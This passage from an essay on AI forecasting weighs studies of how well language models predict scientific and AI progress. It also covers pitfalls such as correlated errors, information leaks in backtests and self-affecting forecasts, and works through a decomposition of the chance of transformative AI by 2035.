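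The case against is that forecasters usually answer questions someone else has written, while researchers have to think of the possibilities themselves. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two tasks in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They wrote questions about 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 and tested six models on those that came after the models' training data ended. Given four options, GPT-5.4 chose the method that had worked 79% of the time. When it had to propose a method, its answers scored only 3.3 out of 10 for resemblance to the one that had worked. Some of its proposals might have worked too, so a low score doesn't prove that they were bad. Still, the AI agents that attempted two NeurIPS papers had a similar weakness. They did the engineering well but made poor choices about what to pursue.

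AI could also automate research without being good at forecasting world events. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 expected AI to progress from programming to research. Better coding is therefore more direct evidence that AI will automate research than better election forecasts are. AI matching human forecasters is modest evidence that transformative AI will arrive earlier, mainly because it shows that models can weigh incomplete evidence when someone has already defined the options.

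The next year or two may provide better evidence. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander suggests watching whether AI forecasts level off near the best human scores or keep improving. If they become much more accurate than human forecasts, that would weaken the argument that people already perform close to the limit in such tasks.

### How well AI forecasts scientific and AI progress

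Wu and colleagues also asked the models whether particular advances would happen by a given date. All six were right about half the time, roughly what guessing would achieve, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. But GPT-5.4 scored only about 50% even on advances from before its training data ended, compared with 49% on later ones. The questions may therefore have depended on details too obscure for the model to know, so its low score is weak evidence that it lacks foresight. All six models were also older than the leading models of late 2026.

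The models tended to predict advances too late. GPT-5.4 was late by an average of 9.5 months and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 12.6. This is partly because the test includes only advances that had happened by March 2026, which would make even an unbiased forecaster look late. Suppose an invention is equally likely to arrive in 2025 or 2029, and a forecaster sensibly predicts 2027. The forecaster looks two years late if it arrives in 2025, but the test leaves it out if it arrives in 2029.

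Other evidence also suggests that AI forecasters underestimate AI progress. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that in summer 2026, both human and AI superforecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and he counts this as a miss. If AI forecasters share superforecasters' habit of expecting little change, they will probably make the same mistakes about AI.

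### From short questions to distant dates

Some of an AI forecaster's skill should carry over to a question about 2035. It can read every published survey, check the arithmetic in a timeline model and repeat the analysis whenever a new result comes out. But developers would have to wait until 2035 to learn how far off its forecast was, and that kind of feedback helps them improve these systems. Metaculus found that two thirds of winning bot makers reviewed their bots' work or worst misses by hand, and several caught errors such as confused units.

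Forecasters also do worse the further ahead they look. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study of how well people could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead did as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. The superforecasters' advantage is impressive, but the end of 2035 is about eleven times as far away as 300 days.

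A model that reads the surveys and essays people have written about AGI may repeat their average opinion. Outcomes can reveal this problem on questions that resolve soon, but not on a question about 2035 until that year arrives. Metaculus once adjusted a prompt to bring a model's forecasts closer to the combined forecast of Metaculus users. On live questions, the new prompt earned an average of 2.76 points per question, while the original earned 4.71.

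Asking the same model many times doesn't help much, because its errors tend to repeat. If the errors of any two of its forecasts have a correlation of 0.9, the average of a thousand forecasts still has about 95% of a single forecast's typical error. Averaging one forecast from each of two different models whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 reduces this to about 89%. Bot makers already combine models from different companies for this reason. But different systems can rely on the same evidence. On Alexander's question about respiratory infections, Preseen's system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, close to FutureSearch's 7%. Their agreement shows that the answer doesn't depend on one system's quirks, but all three could still be wrong.

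Companies that develop AI also have a commercial interest in what their models predict. An early date for AGI might attract investors, and a low estimate of the danger might discourage regulation. Alexander mentions possible bias by companies or governments but gives no example of it in a forecasting system. Bansal and colleagues found that models were no more optimistic about their own research ideas than about other models', though this doesn't test whether a company has influenced a model's answers about AI in general. A better check would be to ask rival companies' models about each other's next releases, because the answers would soon be known.

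Published forecasts can also change the outcome. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, which sells AI forecasts, has already worked for the British government. Suppose an AI disaster has a 50% chance without a published forecast, and every ten percentage points in a published forecast prompt precautions that lower the chance by four points. If a forecaster publishes 50%, the chance falls to 30%. Only a forecast of about 36% would still be correct after publication. A prediction of early AGI could instead bring the date forward by encouraging companies to invest more.

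### Uses that people can check now

AI forecasters are most useful where people can soon check their answers. Mantic's co-founder told The Straits Times that the most advanced systems can write their own questions. Such systems could write hundreds of questions each month about benchmark scores, revenue and the length of tasks that AI completes, and researchers could score these separately from questions about politics or finance. If the forecasts of AI progress were too low month after month, users could correct for it. Many monthly rounds would be more informative than one large batch, because a single new model can affect most of the answers at once.

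Conditional forecasts could help planners prepare for different rates of AI progress. But researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that an AI instructed to assume fast progress raises its estimates for every question about AI without working out what fast progress would imply. A better test would use conditions that are soon settled. For example, researchers could ask what score a company's new model would get if it were released by March, then check the forecast's accuracy if it is.

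Researchers can test whether an AI system's forecasts are consistent without waiting for any outcome. Suppose a system gives transformative AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2035. It also gives a 50% chance that AI will do most research tasks at leading companies by 2028, and puts the chance of transformative AI by 2035 at 50% if that happens and 10% if it doesn't. The last three forecasts imply a 30% chance (0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10%), not 40%, so at least one of the four is wrong. Researchers could also check whether the system's predicted dates change when they ask about occupations instead of tasks, as respondents' dates did in AI Impacts' surveys.

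Some apparent contradictions are harmless. Bastani and colleagues' trends reached parity in June 2026 on dataset questions and March 2026 on market questions, but only in November overall, even though the overall score is the average of the two. This happened because different models led on each question type, and a single model had to do well on both to score well overall. A system can pass every consistency test and still be completely wrong, for example by giving every AI milestone a 0% chance.

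Backtests give quick results, because developers can rerun a system after changing one instruction, but even a small leak of later information can distort them. Metaculus describes a backtest in which the AIA Forecaster system had a Brier score of 0.108, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111. About 1.65% of its search results contained leaked information. Leaks that gave away the answers to just 3% of the questions would be enough to explain its lead, and a system that searches many times per question could easily encounter that many. Telling a model to pretend it doesn't know what happened doesn't reliably solve the problem.

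A trend line is easier to backtest than a language model because it can be fitted only to data from before the forecast date, whereas the model may have learned about later events in training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale of ability and finds that a forecast made from the trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated later progress. This backtest is still imperfect because the researchers who chose the scale already knew what had happened.

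### Breaking down a forecast for 2035

Suppose a planner wants to know the chance of transformative AI by the end of 2035, and asks an AI forecaster two questions that will resolve by the end of 2028. One is whether agents at a leading AI company will complete at least 80% of research tasks that take a person four to eight hours. The other is whether clients in a blind test will accept at least half of the complete projects that AI does for ordinary companies. For simplicity, assume that AI can't pass the client test without also passing the research test. All the numbers are invented.

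| Situation at the end of 2028 | Chance of this situation | Chance of transformative AI by 2035 if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| AI passes neither test | 50% | 10% |
| AI passes only the research test | 30% | 25% |
| AI passes both tests | 20% | 60% |

The overall chance is 0.5 × 10% + 0.3 × 25% + 0.2 × 60%, or 24.5%. People will be able to score the middle column in 2028, but they may have to wait until 2035 to score the last column, and then only for the situation that happened.

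Most of the uncertainty is in the last column. If a better forecaster changed the middle column to 40%, 33% and 27%, the overall chance would rise only to about 28%. Suppose instead that a sceptic and an optimist agree about what will happen by 2028, so both keep the original middle column, but the sceptic changes the last column to 5%, 15% and 30% and the optimist changes it to 20%, 45% and 85%. The sceptic's overall chance is then 13% and the optimist's is 40.5%.

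Even if AI passes both tests, the sceptic will put the chance of transformative AI by 2035 at 30% and the optimist will put it at 85%. They disagree about whether those abilities would be enough to transform society within seven years, and a record of accurate two-year forecasts can't settle that. In 2028, the planner could still ask new two-year questions on which the sceptic and the optimist expect different answers, such as how many companies will have replaced whole teams with AI by 2030.
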